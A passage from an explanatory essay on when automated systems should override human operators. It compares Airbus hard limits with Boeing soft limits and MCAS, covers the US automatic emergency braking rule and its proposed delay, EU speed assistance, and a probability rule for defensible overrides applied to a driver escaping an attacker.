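| Evidence | One sensor | Two sensors; MCAS switches off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| Repetition | Could act again every few seconds | Acts once each time the nose goes too high |
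| Strength | Could overpower the pilots' control columns | Pilots can always counter it with the column alone |

### Hard and soft limits in airliners

Airbus and Boeing disagree about whether a computer should ever be able to overrule the pilot. In normal operation, an Airbus with electronic flight controls has hard limits. Whatever the pilot does with the controls, the computers will not let the aircraft exceed about 2.5 g, bank beyond 67 degrees or stall (lose lift because the wing's angle to the air is too steep). Boeing's 777 has soft limits. The controls become heavier as the aircraft approaches a stall or a steep bank, but a pilot who uses enough force can exceed the limits.

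The case for hard limits is strongest in an emergency, when the pilot has no time for fine control. An Airbus pilot who sees a hillside ahead can pull the stick all the way back, and the computers will hold the aircraft close to its best climb. Without a hard limit, the pilot has to judge by feel how far to pull without stalling. After a US Airways Airbus landed on the Hudson River without engine power in 2009, the NTSB found that the limits had let the captain pull fully back without any risk of stalling, but also that the software had weakened his final attempts to raise the nose.

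The best argument for soft limits is that a damaged aircraft is better than a crash. Regulations require an airliner's structure to withstand 3.75 g, one and a half times its 2.5 g limit, without breaking. Suppose an airliner is in a 20-degree dive at 200 metres per second, 130 metres above the ground. Pulling out at 2.5 g takes about 160 metres, so it crashes. At 3.5 g it takes about 100 metres, so it misses the ground. In 1985 the crew of a China Airlines 747 pulled about 5 g to recover from a fall of nearly 10 kilometres. The aircraft was badly damaged but landed. Defenders of Airbus could reply that hard limits might have kept it from rolling over in the first place.

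A hard limit needs better evidence than a soft one, because pilots cannot override it when it is wrong. In 2008, false angle readings made the computers of a Qantas Airbus A330 pitch the nose down twice, injuring more than 100 people. The aircraft had three angle sensors, but Australian investigators found a flaw in how the software handled bursts of bad data from one of them.

Airbus software drops some of its limits on pilots' commands when the sensors disagree. This keeps bad data from triggering those limits, but it can remove protection when pilots most need it. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the computers turned off stall protection. The crew then stalled the aircraft and did not recover, and 228 people died.

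MCAS fits neither approach. Pulling back on a 737's control column normally interrupts automatic nose-down movement of the stabiliser, but Boeing disabled this for MCAS, which had to work while the pilot was pulling. Boeing, the company best known for giving pilots final authority, did not tell them about this exception.

### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking acts for a second or two when a collision is imminent. *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, in the online US federal code (eCFR), requires new cars to brake for a vehicle ahead at speeds between 10 and 145 km/h, and for pedestrians between 10 and 73 km/h.

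NHTSA wrote the rule to require braking even when it cannot prevent the crash. The agency gives the example of a car at 145 km/h that detects a stopped vehicle only 37 metres ahead. Braking at 0.7 g cuts the impact speed to 119 km/h, which reduces the chance of a death from nearly 20% to 6.8%. (Uber had programmed its test car to do the reverse.)

Carmakers asked NHTSA to allow an off switch for automatic braking. A UN rule already allows one, provided it takes at least two deliberate actions and braking comes back on at the next start. Honda and Porsche also warned that high speeds would cause more false alarms, because the car must identify objects further away, where they cover fewer pixels. NHTSA refused to allow the switch, saying it would reduce the benefit of automatic braking and that carmakers should fix false alarms through better engineering. Police vehicles may have a switch,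 and automatic braking may switch off in a few modes such as towing.

The rule tests for false alarms partly by driving the car over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks. The car must add less than 0.25 g to the driver's own braking. Braking at 0.25 g would slow it by nearly 9 km/h in one second. A needless stop is more serious in a heavy lorry. *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates*, an opinion piece in the truckers' magazine Land Line, recounts how a false activation on a snowy Michigan road made a driver's lorry jackknife.

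The deadline for large carmakers is still 1 September 2029. On 24 November 2026 the agency proposed moving it to 1 September 2031 and asked the public for data on false braking (NHTSA, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). In early tests, 2025 models had still struggled at high speed and in poor light. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* reports that a carmakers' lawsuit against the rule has been on hold since February 2025, and gives NHTSA's original estimate that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year. In *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, Perez (2026) quotes a safety group that calls the delay unnecessary and finds it odd when the same department is speeding up approval of driverless cars, which also rely on automatic braking. Most new cars already have some form of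 the system, so a delay would cause fewer deaths than the estimate might suggest.

### Speed assistance

The European Union requires new cars to have speed assistance. Streetsblog USA's *Feds propose automatic braking rule but its not strong enough advocates warn* (2023) describes it as technology that prompts drivers to brake when they exceed the local limit. Depending on the car, it may sound a warning, push back against the driver's foot or reduce engine power. The driver can still exceed the limit by pressing the accelerator, or switch the system off until the next start.

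It makes sense to give the driver more freedom here than with emergency braking. Speeding raises the risk of a crash over a whole journey, but a crash is seldom a second away, so the driver has time to respond to a prompt. The car can also misread the limit. If it picked up a 50 km/h sign on a slip road and braked hard from 110 km/h on the motorway, it could be hit from behind. The drawback is that speeders are the people the system most needs to influence, and determined ones can ignore it.

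### When a machine override is defensible

The rule for braking at a faint shape also works for overriding a person. The machine should act when the chance of harm exceeds f ÷ (f + L), where f is the harm of a needless override and L is the harm it would prevent. But the relevant chance is now the chance of harm if the machine does nothing:

q = p × (1 − r)

Here p is the probability that the danger is real, and r is the probability that the person will deal with it.

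Suppose f = 10 and L = 1,000, so the threshold is about 1%. A car is four seconds from a stopped lorry, and its software estimates p at 0.9. At that distance, 999 drivers in 1,000 would still brake in time, so r is 0.999, q is 0.09%, and the car should not intervene. One second from impact, only 20% of the drivers who have not yet reacted would avoid the crash, so r is 0.2, q is 72%, and the car should brake. A driverless car has no driver, so r is 0 and it should brake at a much lower p. This is why the F-16's system does nothing in uncertain cases, while a driverless car should usually slow down.

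Five conditions follow for a defensible override.

- **Harm is imminent.** Predictions are usually better close to the event, and a person has fewer chances left to prevent it.
- **The person cannot act in time.** If r is high, most overrides will be needless.
- **False activation is rare and mild.** Pilots and drivers will also switch off a system that keeps interfering.
- **Something independent checks the machine's evidence.** The formula uses the machine's own estimate of p, so one bad sensor can make a false danger look certain, as it did in the 737 MAX.
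- **Control returns to the person.** A single push from MCAS was recoverable, but the pushes kept coming. The handover should also be smooth, as Murphy and Woods required of their robots.

### A driver escaping an attacker

Suppose a driver is stopped at a red light at night when a man starts smashing her window. A second car has pulled across the lane, leaving a narrow gap. She accelerates towards the gap, and her car's software predicts that she will clip the second car.

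Harm is imminent, and the sensors may well be right about the other car. But the driver is alert and has chosen to risk a dented wing, and stopping her beside the attacker would be a serious mistake. A second sensor wouldn't help, because the car can't measure why she is accelerating. The override therefore fails two of the conditions, and she should be able to cancel it.

A driver who presses the accelerator instead of the brake produces much the same signals as one who accelerates to escape danger. Suppose that of 1,000 hard presses towards an obstacle, 990 are mistakes and 10 are escapes. If braking prevents 10 units of harm in each mistake and causes 100 in each escape, it prevents 9,900 units and causes 1,000. The car should therefore brake first and then let the driver cancel, for instance by lifting her foot and pressing again. Someone who has confused the pedals is more likely to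 keep pressing. Cancelling might delay an escaping driver by a second, which could matter, but at 15 km/h the car would have stopped within about two metres.

The UN rule requires drivers to be able to interrupt emergency braking, and suggests flooring the accelerator as one way to do it. This lets a driver accelerate away from danger, but it also releases the brakes for someone who has pressed the accelerator instead of the brake by mistake. The US tests don't establish what should happen when a driver floors the accelerator during emergency braking, because the test driver releases it after the warning.

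The case is harder if the attacker is standing in front of the car. The law may allow the driver to drive at him in self-defence, but the car cannot tell whether he is an attacker or a passer-by, and some drivers use cars as weapons. Wrongly cancelling the braking could kill someone, so designers have a good argument for making it harder to cancel. The driver could still reverse if the road behind is clear.
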